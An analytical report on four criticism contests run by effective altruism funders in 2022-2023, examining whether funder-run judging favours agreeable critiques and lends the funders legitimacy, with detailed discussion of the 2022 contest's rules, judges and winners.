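# Criticism contests run by funders: do they favour agreeable critiques and lend funders legitimacy?

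## What these contests are and what they are accused of

A criticism contest is an open call with prizes for arguments that something the sponsor believes or does is wrong. Between June 2022 and March 2023, organisations in effective altruism announced four such contests. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, and the name also covers the network of organisations and donors around it. Entrants criticised cost estimates for charities, forecasts about artificial intelligence, the management of particular organisations and sometimes the movement's basic assumptions.

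In each of the four contests, a grantmaker provided the money, and its staff or people close to it were the judges. The grantmaker's own beliefs, grants or grantees were among the things being criticised. Critics of this arrangement think it produces good publicity and criticism that funders find comfortable. Its defenders think it produces useful corrections, and that only the funder can say what changed its mind.

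The case for paying critics starts from the fact that good criticism is a public good. Someone who finds a mistake in a charity evaluator's spreadsheet helps every donor who relies on it, but can't charge them for the work. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, expected good criticism to be in short supply, partly because checking other people's facts is thankless. They added that nonprofits get weak signals of failure. A company that makes no profit eventually closes, while a charity can keep raising money whether or not its programmes work. Coefficient Giving (2025) makes the same complaint about philanthropy in general.

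A prize can be small compared with the funding a critique affects. In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had overrated deworming programmes by assuming that their long-term benefits never fade. GiveWell later estimated that the correction would have influenced roughly $2 million to $8 million of funding, and gave the institute $20,000.

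Pay is only part of the problem, because many of the people who know a funder's work best live on its grants or hope to. At the end of 2021, two researchers published a critique of the methods that dominate the study of existential risk (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse). One of them wrote that senior colleagues had tried to stop the paper for fear of offending funders, but admitted not knowing whether the fear was warranted. A prize gives critics some pay but does little to ease this fear, since a single $5,000 award is poor compensation for a lost salary. The 2022 contest did accept anonymous entries, which helps critics who can't be identified from the inside knowledge they reveal.

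### Who paid whom

Four organisations recur in this report. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a nonprofit that runs the effective altruism movement's online forum and conferences and supports its local groups. GiveWell estimates how much good charities do per dollar, mostly in global health, and recommends the best of them to donors. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The FTX Future Fund spent money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. The fund opened in February 2022, and FTX went bankrupt that November. By then the fund had given away over $190 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

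CEA depended on both grantmakers. By August 2022 it had received over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $14 million from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund also gave $15 million to Longview, which listed two of the Fund's own people as advisers. They were Nick Beckstead, the Fund's chief executive, and Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism.

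Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in 2017. Its support for GiveWell is capped at 20 percent of GiveWell's operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). It gives much more to the charities that GiveWell recommends, and *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* puts the planned amount for 2022/2023 at $500 million. The two organisations have remained connected since the contests. Tuna now sits on GiveWell's board, GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's, and GiveWell has reported a renewed funding commitment that it had not expected.

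The Future Fund's regranting programme supplied the prizes for the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest (red teaming means attacking a plan to find its weak points). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) helped to run the contest, and the judges included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff and several people from CEA. So entrants had trouble finding a target in which the judges had no stake.

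The other three contests had narrower subjects. GiveWell invited critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022), telling entrants that excellent work might redirect millions of dollars. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed the Fund's probabilities about advanced AI by enough. After the bankruptcy Beckstead, who had by then left the Fund, warned entrants that they would very probably never be paid. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, presented theirs as the successor to that prize, with much smaller sums. Schukraft counted 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and Good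 Ventures lists the $225,000 for the winners among its grants in *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

| Contest | Announced | Sponsor | Judges | Prize money | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest | June 2022 | FTX Future Fund regranting programme, with support from CEA | The organisers and a panel, many of them from EA organisations | $120,000 awarded | 341 |
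| Change Our Mind Contest | September 2022 | GiveWell | GiveWell | $99,500 awarded, plus $20,000 for the earlier deworming critique | 49 |
| AI Worldview Prize | September 2022 | FTX Future Fund | The Fund, with a check by outside forecasters | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize on offer; payment very unlikely | No count; the Fund's team resigned before the deadline |
| AI Worldviews Contest | March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | An anonymous panel of its staff | $225,000 awarded | 135 |

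The judges of the 2022 EA contest and of the two AI contests used some form of the persuasion criterion, which scores an entry by how much it changes the judges' minds. GiveWell named its contest after the same idea. The criterion suits a funder that wants to know where it is wrong, and it explains why funders judged the entries themselves. Its drawback is that the more firmly a panel holds a mistaken belief, the worse a correct critique of that belief will score.

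### Kinds of critique

In a within-framework critique, the critic accepts the target's goals and methods but argues that the target applied them wrongly. In a fundamental critique, the critic rejects the goals, the methods or the target's right to decide. The same charity recommendation can be criticised in either way.

GiveWell recommends the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. Mosquitoes can evolve resistance to the insecticide, and Isobel Phillips argued in an entry to GiveWell's contest that better modelling of this resistance might raise or lower the estimated cost per life saved by up to 20 percent. Critics who argue this way dispute a parameter but take for granted that donors should compare charities by results per dollar and that GiveWell may do the comparing.

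A fundamental critique of the same recommendation might start with how GiveWell ranks bed nets against cash transfers, which requires it to decide how much extra income for poor families is worth as much as a child's life. The critic could argue that the people who live with the result should make that trade-off, rather than a research organisation and its donors in other countries. Even a perfect model of insecticide resistance would not answer this objection.

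Fundamental critiques are not always easy to separate from calls for different priorities. In *Framing Criticisms of Effective Altruism*, Freitas-Groff (2015) noticed that many critics call effective altruism flawed because effective altruists ignore X, which is important. He replied that if X is important, it follows only that effective altruists should work on it. A critic who means to reject the enterprise may in effect be asking for a change of priorities. Freitas-Groff allowed that the argument has more force against the community, since its members are the ones ignoring X. Two people who honestly count the fundamental critiques among a contest's winners may therefore get different totals, because each has to decide where to draw the line.

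The distinction between agreeable critiques and within-framework critiques matters more for judging the contests. An agreeable critique is one that its target loses little by accepting, and a within-framework critique isn't necessarily agreeable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came close to equating the two in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, his entry in the 2022 contest. He wrote that the movement wants criticism of its tactics and mostly of its strategy too, "but only within the framework".

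Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued nearly the opposite in Astral Codex Ten's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. He observed that psychiatrists readily agree that their field is systemically racist, but take offence when somebody asks why they prescribe esketamine instead of racemic ketamine, an older form of the drug. The question about ketamine implies that a particular doctor is failing their patients, whereas the broad accusation names nobody and requires no specific action.

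Both writers are partly right. A critique can be agreeable because it is a correction so narrow that nothing depends on it, or because it is a broad criticism so vague that nobody has to act. Whether a winning entry was agreeable therefore depends on what the sponsor had to change or give up by accepting it, and the breadth of the entry's target is a poor guide to that.

### Three charges, and what would count as evidence

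People who object to funder-run contests tend to make several complaints together, but each can be true or false independently of the others.

One charge is that contests judged by the criticised party favour agreeable critiques. The best test would be to have the same entries judged again by people whom the criticised party does not employ and cannot choose, pay or overrule at will. If these independent judges ranked the critiques that are hardest for the criticised party to accept much higher, the charge would gain a lot of support, while matching rankings would count heavily against it. The Future Fund planned a somewhat similar check, in which outside forecasters would look for entries that its staff had wrongly passed over, but FTX collapsed first.

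Without such a comparison, one has to check whether the winning critiques moved money, ended a programme or embarrassed specific people. Winners that did would weaken the charge. A list of mild winners supports it only a little, because judging is one step in selection, the whole process that decides which critiques people write, enter, reward and act on. If critics with more damaging things to say expected to lose and stayed away, even fair judges would have had mostly mild entries to choose from. Judges may also reasonably prefer narrow claims because they can check them.

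**Fundamental challenges go unrewarded.** The number of prizes won by fundamental critiques means little unless we also know how many were entered and how good they were. A fundamental critique that informed outsiders rated highly and the panel ignored would be strong evidence for the charge. The charge would fail if fundamental critiques won prizes about as often as equally well-argued entries of other kinds.

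In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who had read 170 of the 2022 entries reported that most critics make the same points, some of them dating from 2011. The judge suggested that either the movement does not respond to its critics or the critics do not read one another. In the first case, a panel that marks down an old objection for lack of novelty may be punishing critics for the movement's failure to act.

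This charge is also distinct from the complaint about agreeable critiques, since judges who prefer painless criticism might still give many prizes to fundamental critiques if these were vague enough. A suspicious observer could add that organisations accept specific criticism in order to fend off the paradigmatic kind, a view that Alexander states concisely but rejects in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. Showing that organisations have this motive would take evidence about their intentions, which a list of winners can't provide.

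**The contest lends the funder legitimacy and replaces accountability.** An organisation gains legitimacy when others become more willing to accept its power as proper, whether or not its conduct has improved. It is accountable when it must explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Contest entrants can question and judge a funder but cannot impose consequences, so the funder can award the prize and carry on as before.

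Evidence for this charge would include donors, journalists or other grantmakers treating a contest as a reason to trust its sponsor, or a sponsor pointing to its contest when asked for an outside audit. Evidence against it would include indifference among outsiders, or a sponsor that also submitted to stronger checks. Vaintrob and her co-organisers denied that their contest was about making EA look open-minded, but the charge is about effects rather than intentions. There is at least one small sign of an effect. In late 2022 another funder, Open Philanthropy (2022), welcomed the Future Fund's AI prize as a healthy example of openness to criticism. This does not show whether anyone accepted the Fund's power more readily or dropped a demand for oversight as a result.

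The complaint about biased judging can be true even if the complaint about legitimacy is false. If a panel always picks the mildest critiques, outsiders who know who sat on it may discount the result. The funder then gains no trust, people keep asking for an audit, and the damage is limited to wasted prize money and some missed corrections. The reverse is also possible, and perhaps more worrying. Perfectly fair judging makes the contest more impressive, which gives the funder a better excuse for not answering to anyone else.

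## The 2022 effective altruism contest: its rules and the objection to them

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, the first and broadest of the four, had three organisers. Lizka Vaintrob was the content specialist at CEA, Fin Moorhouse was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Joshua Teperowski Monrad worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving, which advises donors. They proposed the contest on the EA Forum in March 2022, took comments, and published the rules on 1 June. Entrants had until 1 September to submit.

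### What the organisers asked for

The Future Fund paid for the prizes through its regranting programme, which let people outside its staff recommend grants. Vaintrob and colleagues planned to give away $100,000, in first prizes of $20,000, second prizes of $5,000 and honourable mentions of $1,000. They offered another $100,000 for a critique likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment in effective altruism". Anyone who referred a winning piece that its author had not entered would get a bounty worth 5 percent of the prize, and writers who couldn't afford to do a large project could ask for money in advance. Only work from late March 2022 onwards was eligible, which excluded a decade of older criticism.

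For the persuasion criterion, the organisers gave judges the question "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind about something ..." Judges could count becoming much more or less confident of a claim as a change of mind, even if they did not reverse their view. The organisers also listed seven virtues they would look for in judging.

| Virtue | What the organisers wanted |
|---|---|
| Critical | A questioning stance towards some part of EA theory or practice, whatever the conclusion |
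| Important | Issues that matter for the movement's ability to do the most good |
| Constructive and action-relevant | Where possible, a specific and realistic action or change of belief |
| Transparent and legible | Openness about expertise, confidence and data, in a form that is easy to argue with |
| Aware | Attention to existing replies to the argument |
| Novel | New arguments, or familiar ones put in a new way |
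| Focused | A few arguments about a few targets |

They also warned against personal attacks, and cautioned entrants against criticising an individual's actions or motives, especially without asking the person first.

The organisers suggested some formats for people unsure how to begin. In a minimal trust investigation, the writer works through the case for and against a claim without relying on other people's judgement. Members of a red team could argue against something they believed in. Entrants could also trace citations, evaluate an organisation, work with an opponent to pin down a disagreement, or describe something about EA that confused them. Or they could "steelman" existing criticism by putting it in its strongest form for EA readers.

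The panel had thirteen members, including the organisers. Among them were Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, four people from CEA's staff or board, and a research fellow at Longview, which also had Future Fund money. A few had looser ties to the movement's institutions, such as the blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies and a law student who used to work at a Georgetown think tank. At least two judges would read each entry, and no judge could veto a winner. Judges were to step aside if a conflict of interest might prevent a fair evaluation, and entrants could ask that a particular judge step aside.

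Readers began to question the panel within days. One asked how many of the judges were longtermists (people who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority) and predicted that the contest would pay people for "parroting back the status quo". Gavin Leech, one of the judges, replied that a better question was how often the judges change their minds. Moorhouse said that insiders were chosen because their presence showed that the movement's big organisations were invested in the contest, and because people who know a part of EA well are best placed to see which critiques of it are underrated.

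Lizka, finm and jtm (2022), writing under their forum names, first described the plan in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*. In response, a reader named John Halstead suggested another approach, paying philosophers from outside the movement, such as Michael Huemer and David Enoch, to criticise essays on its core ideas. This would have guaranteed some criticism from people with no stake in EA, which an open call can't do.

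### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the organisers had unintentionally told critics to soften their criticism, but he began *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* with praise. He was glad that the contest existed, paid well, offered a bigger prize for an especially powerful critique, and gave entrants guidance on technique. He loved the question about changed minds. He thought the contest was worth running as long as nobody took it as proof that EA had dealt with the deeper challenges he wanted to see.

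Those challenges concerned what he called the framework. He listed 21 assumptions that he believed underlay the contest, including utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being), an emphasis on what can be measured, and the distribution of money through grant applications. He strongly disagreed with 13 of them. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge disagreed with the essay but was impressed by the list and found only two errors in it.

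Mowshowitz conceded that a literal reader could often deny that the rules meant what he took them to mean. He was describing the impression the rules would leave on someone deciding what to write. Comparing his interpretation with the wording therefore can't refute him outright, but it does show how much of that impression came from the organisers and how much came from him.

He asked why the judges should look separately for the seven virtues, since most of them help an essay to change minds. If an essay's clarity helps to persuade the judges, giving marks for clarity as well counts it twice. An essay that shook the judges' views but lacked several virtues might then lose to a tidier one that hardly affected them. He thought the contest resembled a teacher who docks marks when a report has the wrong margins, rather than one who explains that a good report will probably take four or five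 pages.

The wording supports Mowshowitz only in part. The organisers did promise to look out for the virtues during judging, and Lizka and finm (2022) called transparent and legible reasoning "one of the most important criteria for submissions" in a guide published the same day, *Resource for criticisms and red teaming*. But directly below the list of virtues, Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that they didn't expect every winner to do well on every criterion, and they described the criteria as aids to changing people's minds. Mowshowitz's quotation of the list stops just before those lines. He did quote a similar answer from the Q&A, which told entrants that a submission need not fulfil all the criteria, but he took the word "requirements" in it as confirmation that the judges would be ticking boxes. This reading seems strained, because the organisers were explaining that unmet requirements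 should not keep anyone from entering. Still, they published no weights, so entrants couldn't know how much a missing virtue would count against a submission.

His remedy was to judge entries only by whether they changed minds, but this might not have helped the critics he was worried about. The judge who liked his list argued in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that really fundamental challenges don't change people's minds when they read them. They make a reader notice a problem a little more often, and after about three years the reader thinks differently and has forgotten the essay. The organisers of the 2022 contest planned to announce winners within a month of the deadline. If the judge is right, a panel deciding in September whether an August essay had changed its mind would tend to favour corrections that readers can absorb quickly.

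Mowshowitz found the request for constructive criticism more worrying than the other virtues. Organisations often suppress bad news by telling people not to raise a problem unless they have a solution, and he expected critics to interpret the request that way. A red team's job is to find where a plan will fail. Fixing the plan is a separate task, and sometimes the honest advice is to abandon it.

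The organisers' rules were again milder than the objection suggested. They told entrants that "It's fine to just point out where something is going wrong", although a concrete suggestion would be even better, and they counted a recommended change of belief as constructive. A critic with no fix could therefore enter and win. But Lizka and finm also promised "bonus points for concrete solutions", which put entrants without one at a disadvantage because they were competing for the same prizes. They explained that finding flaws is much easier than suggesting improvements that work, so critical writing tends to become cynical and unproductive unless someone counters that tendency.

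That is a sensible reason if you have to act on the criticism, but the push for solutions doesn't affect all critics equally. Someone who finds a missing cost in a charity evaluator's spreadsheet can usually add it, but a critic who argues that the evaluator shouldn't weigh poor people's incomes against children's lives would have to design another way of making that decision, which is much harder than showing that the present one is wrong. So I think Mowshowitz's point holds here in a weaker form. The rules let in critics who had no solution but put them at a disadvantage, and fundamental critics were more likely to lack one.

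Mowshowitz's suspicion of the word "critical" is easier to answer. The organisers had explained that an entrant could take a critical approach, check the sources and conclude that the original work was broadly right. To Mowshowitz this was nearly the opposite of asking for criticism, and it suggested that they wanted essays that look like challenges but end in agreement. The clause came from comments on the March post. One reader imagined starting an essay unsure whether EA should give much weight to neglectedness (how little attention a problem already gets) and deciding along the way that it should. If only negative conclusions could win, that writer would have a reason to fake one. Another reader had the same worry, and Moorhouse promised to make the point clear in the final rules. He added that convincing negative conclusions about key claims are probably more informative than confirmations.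 The organisers were trying to avoid biasing the results, but the clause also opened the contest to entries that their targets could accept without changing anything.

Mowshowitz expected the suggested formats to produce narrow checks. He wrote of red teaming and similar exercises, "You're sizing up the fish but you're not going to notice the water." He also worried that an EA writer steelmanning an outsider's argument might remove the part that EA readers most need to hear. And he saw no format for a critic who simply wanted to state a central disagreement of their own.

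He was right about the gap, but the formats were optional, and a red team can attack either utilitarianism or a cost estimate. In the opening lines of the announcement, the organisers also invited philosophical critiques. They leaned towards narrow work but didn't exclude anything else. They wrote that they were likely to reward essays about specific texts, choices or claims, and that focused critiques from experts had an especially good chance of being new.

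His objection to the judges depended on his objection to the virtues. He said the panel consisted entirely of insiders, but admitted that he hadn't noticed this until somebody pointed it out. He also accepted much of the case for such a panel. If the aim is to change minds in EA, only people in EA can report whether theirs have changed. He thought insiders became a serious problem when they scored anything else, because their idea of good criticism would then decide who won. "Entirely" may be too strong, as Moorhouse doubted that every judge would strongly identify as an effective altruist. The recusal rule was a safeguard for critics of CEA, since nine judges had no position there, but it could do little for critics of the whole movement, in which nearly all the judges had some stake.

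Mowshowitz's essay won one of the lesser prizes. He later commented on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers, that the essay was "largely a failed experiment" and hadn't changed minds, though he thought the small prize in a sense proved its point. One reader disagreed, saying the essay had aged very well since FTX collapsed.

### The church and the pastor

While the contest was still open, Scott Alexander collected readers' responses to his essay on criticism, which had argued for specific complaints over sweeping ones. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a reading of the collection on 29 July. In one response, a reader called Kronopath reported having briefly considered entering the contest but being put off for the reasons Mowshowitz gave. This is only one person, but it is the kind of effect Mowshowitz had predicted.

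Kronopath asked people to imagine the Catholic Church holding an essay contest about its own sins. In the fine print, the Church implies that it will define sin by the teachings of Jesus and that a select group of cardinals will judge the essays. Anyone who thinks that the Church misreads those teachings, or that the teachings are mistaken, will see little point in entering. Kronopath believed that the EA contest worked the same way, with EA's version of utilitarianism in place of Jesus's teachings.

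Alexander thought this was a good point and answered it in Astral Codex Ten with an analogy to a smaller church. A new pastor asks his congregation for criticism, hoping to learn that he sings the hymns off-key or that the picnic never has enough food, and somebody tells him that there is no God. Alexander agreed that a pastor should want to know this if it is true, but saw nothing wrong with the pastor replying that he had been looking for a different kind of criticism. However, he said the pastor must say beforehand what he wants and must at some point have thought responsibly about whether God exists.

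This is a good defence of limited contests. An organisation can't reopen its founding questions every time it asks for advice, and people who know the limits in advance can decide whether to spend their time on an entry. But Alexander admitted that he hadn't checked what the EA contest's organisers did and didn't want, so his reply doesn't establish whether they met the first condition.

Vaintrob and colleagues called the contest's remit broad, asked for assessments of normative as well as empirical claims, and told newcomers that broad criticisms of effective altruism were welcome. They refused to list topics because any list would leave something out, and they didn't mention utilitarianism. The nearest thing to Kronopath's fine print is their definition of importance, which refers to "our ability to do the most good as a movement". A critic who thinks that doing the most good is the wrong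 aim, or that the movement shouldn't exist, would struggle to show importance in that sense. But the phrase appears in a list of optional virtues, so it doesn't clearly tell entrants that such criticisms are off limits.

The organisers therefore can't use the pastor's defence. Most of their wording suggests they wanted fundamental critiques, in which case they don't need it. If in practice they wanted only advice that accepted their basic beliefs, they didn't say so, and people who spent the summer questioning those beliefs would have a fair complaint.

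Alexander's second condition is harder to check. In the same post, he wrote that the broad criticisms of EA on another reader's list had all been discussed many times, and that people who still support the movement have some argument against them. But an objection can be discussed many times without being answered well, and in his example the pastor alone decides whether he has thought about God responsibly enough.

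His reply also defends only the pastor's right to choose the subject. It doesn't address Kronopath's complaint about the judges, who are the cardinals in the analogy. Even a pastor who asks only about his singing may not be the best judge of it.

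## What the 2022 contest rewarded, and how its judges explained it

The organisers received 341 entries and announced the winners about a month after the deadline. They awarded $120,000 to 31 entries, $20,000 more than planned. Four top prizes totalled $65,000, seven second prizes of $5,000 each totalled $35,000, and twenty honourable mentions of $1,000 each totalled $20,000. Nobody won the extra $100,000 that Vaintrob and colleagues had offered for work likely to change the movement's course, and the organisers didn't mention it when they announced the results.

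### The winners

The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two posts about cost-effectiveness models. Bates, a self-described relative outsider to EA, rebuilt GiveWell's model and found a confusing structure and some minor errors. Bates's main complaint was that GiveWell enters its best guess for each quantity but doesn't calculate how far off the final answer could be. The second post explained the standard tools health economists use for this. An outside expert whom the judges consulted called the work a gift to GiveWell, because replicating a complex model is tedious and often thankless.

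Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation is needed to develop such a system by comparing it with biological processes, including the evolution of the human brain. Lin objected that evolution's success in producing intelligence makes the evolutionary figure an upper limit only if researchers can specify a set of algorithms that contains a capable one and search it efficiently, which nobody knew how to do. Lin also gave reasons to doubt that the AI architectures of 2022 would scale up to general intelligence.

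The other $20,000 prize went to Lukas Gloor for an essay on population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people will exist. Gloor started from the individual decision-maker, whereas philosophers usually start from an axiology, an account of which outcomes are objectively better. He argued that everyone must follow a minimal morality, roughly "don't be a jerk", and that what people do beyond that is in important ways up to them. Someone can then devote their life to helping as many people as possible without implying that everyone else must.

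The size of the prizes didn't track how much a critique's target had to change. The judges published their reservations about each winner along with their praise, and they weren't sure that Bates's findings should change GiveWell's charity recommendations at all. Some also thought Bates overstated things by calling the missing uncertainty analysis "extremely severe". By contrast, GiveWell had already said that the Happier Lives Institute's deworming critique would have redirected millions of dollars. That critique won an honourable mention, and the panel paid 25 times as much for Bates's. The judges valued Bates's lessons for other models, and they suspected that the deworming critique might have overestimated how fast the benefits fade.

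The panel rewarded criticism of powerful organisations, including two that had people among the judges. One of the $5,000 prizes went to an anonymous critic of CEA, which was helping to run the contest and had several people on the panel. The critic listed understaffed projects, missing evaluations and poor public communication over several years. Another went to Nuño Sempere, who examined $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform and estimated that they had done less good than its grants in global health. Open Philanthropy's chief of staff was a judge. The judges praised Sempere for taking on an important target, although at least one of them thought he insinuated too much about why the grants had been made. In several cases like these, a judge with inside knowledge stepped aside.

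Sempere also won $1,000 for a critique he had shown privately to the organisation it criticised. The judges accepted his argument that keeping it private would lead to a better outcome, but encouraged him to report within twelve months on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the piece if the organisation hadn't dealt with his main claims. They attached no such deadline to any other prize.

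### What the winners were aimed at

The table groups the 31 entries by what would have to change first if their criticism were right: (1) a number or the method behind it, (2) the conduct of a named organisation, (3) a choice of cause or a shared practice, or (4) the moral and methodological assumptions of the whole movement. Bates's two posts shared one award but count as two entries.

| Target | Winning entries | Number | Prize money |
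|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation or model | Bates on GiveWell's model; Bates on uncertainty analysis; Lin on the AI forecast; Crisford on "anthropic shadow"; Nolan on GiveWell's estimate for cash transfers; McGuire, Dupret and Plant on deworming | 6 | $52,000 |
| An organisation | Anonymous on Animal Charity Evaluators; anonymous on CEA; Sempere on Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants; Plant on how Open Philanthropy chooses causes; Sempere's private entry | 5 | $17,000 |
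| A cause or strategy | Belfield on arms races; Thorstad on existential risk; Lifland on how to argue for reducing it; "cwa" on climate change; Biteau on declining energy supplies; Van Nostrand on vegan nutrition; Kulveit on the harm money can do; anonymous on hiring; Rowe's list of missing critiques; "Helen" on disillusionment | 10 | $14,000 |
| The movement's foundations | Gloor on population ethics; Alterman on treating all of life as a means; Nielsen on EA as a whole; Côté and Steuwer on marginal reasoning; Plant on moral uncertainty; Pettigrew on expected utility; Vinding on creating happy people; Greenberg on moral anti-realism; Mowshowitz on the contest's assumptions; Fortier-Dubois on aesthetics | 10 | $37,000 |

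Entries on calculations won the most money relative to their number, making up a fifth of the winning entries but receiving 43 percent of the prize money. Entries on foundations did better than the contest's reputation would suggest, though more than half of their prize money went to Gloor.

Some of these placements are debatable. Anthropic shadow is the idea that estimates of catastrophic risk need adjusting because nobody could have observed a history in which humanity died out. Toby Crisford's argument against it is philosophical, but it counts as a calculation because accepting it would change a risk estimate. David Thorstad used a formal model of the value of the future to show what else someone who thinks extinction risk is high must believe for reducing that risk to be enormously valuable, so his target is a cause. Michael Plant's review of Open Philanthropy could as easily belong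 with the critiques of philosophical foundations, since he was questioning the philosophical assumptions behind the funder's choice of causes.

Abraham Rowe's *Critiques of EA that I want to read* (2022) is the oddest entry. It lists criticisms that he hoped somebody else would write because he didn't have time, and he warned that he wouldn't necessarily agree with them. The judges found the list vague and partly unoriginal but liked the discussion it started. Only some of the listed criticisms attack EA's foundations.

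Someone sorting more strictly could move Mowshowitz, Fortier-Dubois and the Côté and Steuwer essay out of the last row, and someone sorting more loosely could add Rowe, "Helen" and Plant's review. The number of entries about foundations could therefore range from seven to thirteen. Each of these six entries won $1,000, so the division of the money would hardly change.

An entry about the foundations may aim to repair them, so not every such entry is a fundamental critique. Plant, for example, proposed a way for people unsure which moral theory is right to bargain between the theories, which an effective altruist could readily adopt. Nielsen, Alterman and Mowshowitz each reject something closer to the movement's core. So, arguably, do Gloor, who gives up the idea of an objective good for everyone to maximise, and Pettigrew, who challenges the usual rule for choosing under risk. Three to five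 of the 31 are therefore fundamental critiques.

A commenter on the EA Forum reached a similar number with a different list. Going by the organisers' summaries, the commenter counted four winners as criticism of effective altruism: those by Alterman, Nielsen, Rowe and "Helen". The commenter wanted criticism that a sceptical outsider might make, or that might lead a member to think less of the movement or leave it. Nearly all the philosophy fails this test, since few people would leave because of an argument about expected utility. "Helen" described the disillusionment that many members go through and advised them to keep friends and plans outside EA, so her entry qualifies. The table lists it under strategy because she asked for a change in how members live.

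The commenter left Mowshowitz out, saying he criticised the contest and not EA. That seems too narrow, as his list of 21 assumptions was about the movement and the judges valued the essay mainly for that list. But including him doesn't change the commenter's conclusion that the contest was mostly not about criticism of EA in the ordinary sense. It is harder to tell whether this reflects badly on the judges without knowing what the other 310 entries were like. The organisers declined to publish even their list of about 60 finalists, because they hadn't vetted those pieces enough to highlight them.

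### "EA judo"

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, began his notes on effective altruism before the contest was announced and didn't aim them at effective altruists. He admired much about the movement, including friends who had given away most of their income and one who had donated a kidney to a stranger. But he wanted to know why the movement's way of thinking felt foreign to him, and part of his answer was about criticism.

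Nielsen noticed that critics usually say EA is wrong about what does the most good, for example that it should fund science instead of bed nets or trust randomised trials less. An effective altruist can thank them, ask for the evidence and carry on, because EA is the project of working out what does the most good and such criticism contributes to it. Nielsen called this move "EA judo" and thought it could absorb at least half of the outside criticism he had heard. His example was an interview in which the economist Russ Roberts believed he was disagreeing with EA while his host, Rob Wiblin, turned each objection into an ordinary EA debate. Freitas-Groff made the same move in 2015, replying to critics that if X is important, then effective altruists should work on it.

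Nielsen called the move one of the movement's most attractive features, because it keeps the answers open to revision, but he worried about people using it too often. If a set of principles keeps producing bad results and its supporters keep replying that they will do better next time, the principles may be at fault. Distress was the bad result that concerned him most. He quoted a former member who used to convert the price of dinner into a fraction of a life he could have saved. Members cope by making exceptions, such as a budget for ice cream or permission to have children, and Nielsen saw so many exceptions that he concluded the principle was the wrong foundation for a life. He also denied that there is a single quantity of good to maximise, and he admitted that he offered no replacement for the principle.

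The judges gave him $5,000. They called the essay a very strong critique of the movement as a whole, and several of them used the phrase "EA judo" afterwards. They marked it down for not offering an alternative.

The prize for Nielsen's essay is weak evidence either for or against the movement. It could be seen as EA judo, because the movement thanked someone who rejects its central principle for his useful feedback and paid him. But on that reading the judges couldn't have done anything right, since ignoring the essay would have been worse. It would count against the movement if its members adopted the phrase "EA judo" but didn't question the principle Nielsen was attacking.

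Mowshowitz's honourable mention raises the same difficulty. Every judge had a conflict of interest, because he was criticising the contest they were judging, and at least one stepped aside. The rest were divided, and many disagreed with his claims about criticism. They also complained that the essay was long and convoluted and recommended little that people in EA could act on. Mowshowitz later wrote that he wouldn't bother if he had to do it again. He had wanted the judges to apply only the persuasion criterion, but he came to think the essay had changed no minds. If so, $1,000 might even be generous under that criterion.

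The judges' complaints support the worry that critics without a solution would be at a disadvantage. They faulted five of the ten entries about foundations for being abstract, vague or hard to act on. One judge suspected that the pieces most critical of basic assumptions tended to have the least crisp recommendations. The judge suggested an innocent reason, which is that laying new foundations and deriving clear actions from them both take so much work that hardly anyone does both in one essay.

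The organisers had tried to correct for this. They didn't allow vetoes or require an entry to satisfy everyone, because they thought either rule would favour uncontroversial work. A challenge to the movement's basic framework could win if a few judges argued strongly for it, even when others doubted its value. This probably helped some of the entries in the last row of the table.

### Two judges look back

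A judge writing as "technicalities" published a retrospective, *What I learned from the criticism contest*, on 1 October 2022. The judge had read 170 entries, half the total, and found dozens of new points among the repetition. The judge thought almost all the papers by academics attacked EA as it was in about 2015, before the movement turned towards the long-term future and away from public calculation. Some criticised only what Peter Singer had written in 2009. If that is right, a number of outside critics lost because their criticism was out of date, which is a fair reason to lose. It would also mean that they had less access than insiders to the current version of the movement, a disadvantage that even a fair-minded judge could not remove.

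The two entries that most changed the judge's mind, Étienne Fortier-Dubois's on aesthetics and Elizabeth Van Nostrand's on vegan nutrition, each won only $1,000. Van Nostrand argued that EA encourages people to become vegan without telling them enough about the health risks. The judge, who had been vegan for ten years, came to think that EA had got its message wrong and plausibly done some harm. The contest was supposed to reward this sort of change, but a panel has to combine its members' scores, and an essay that transforms one judge's view may not impress the others.

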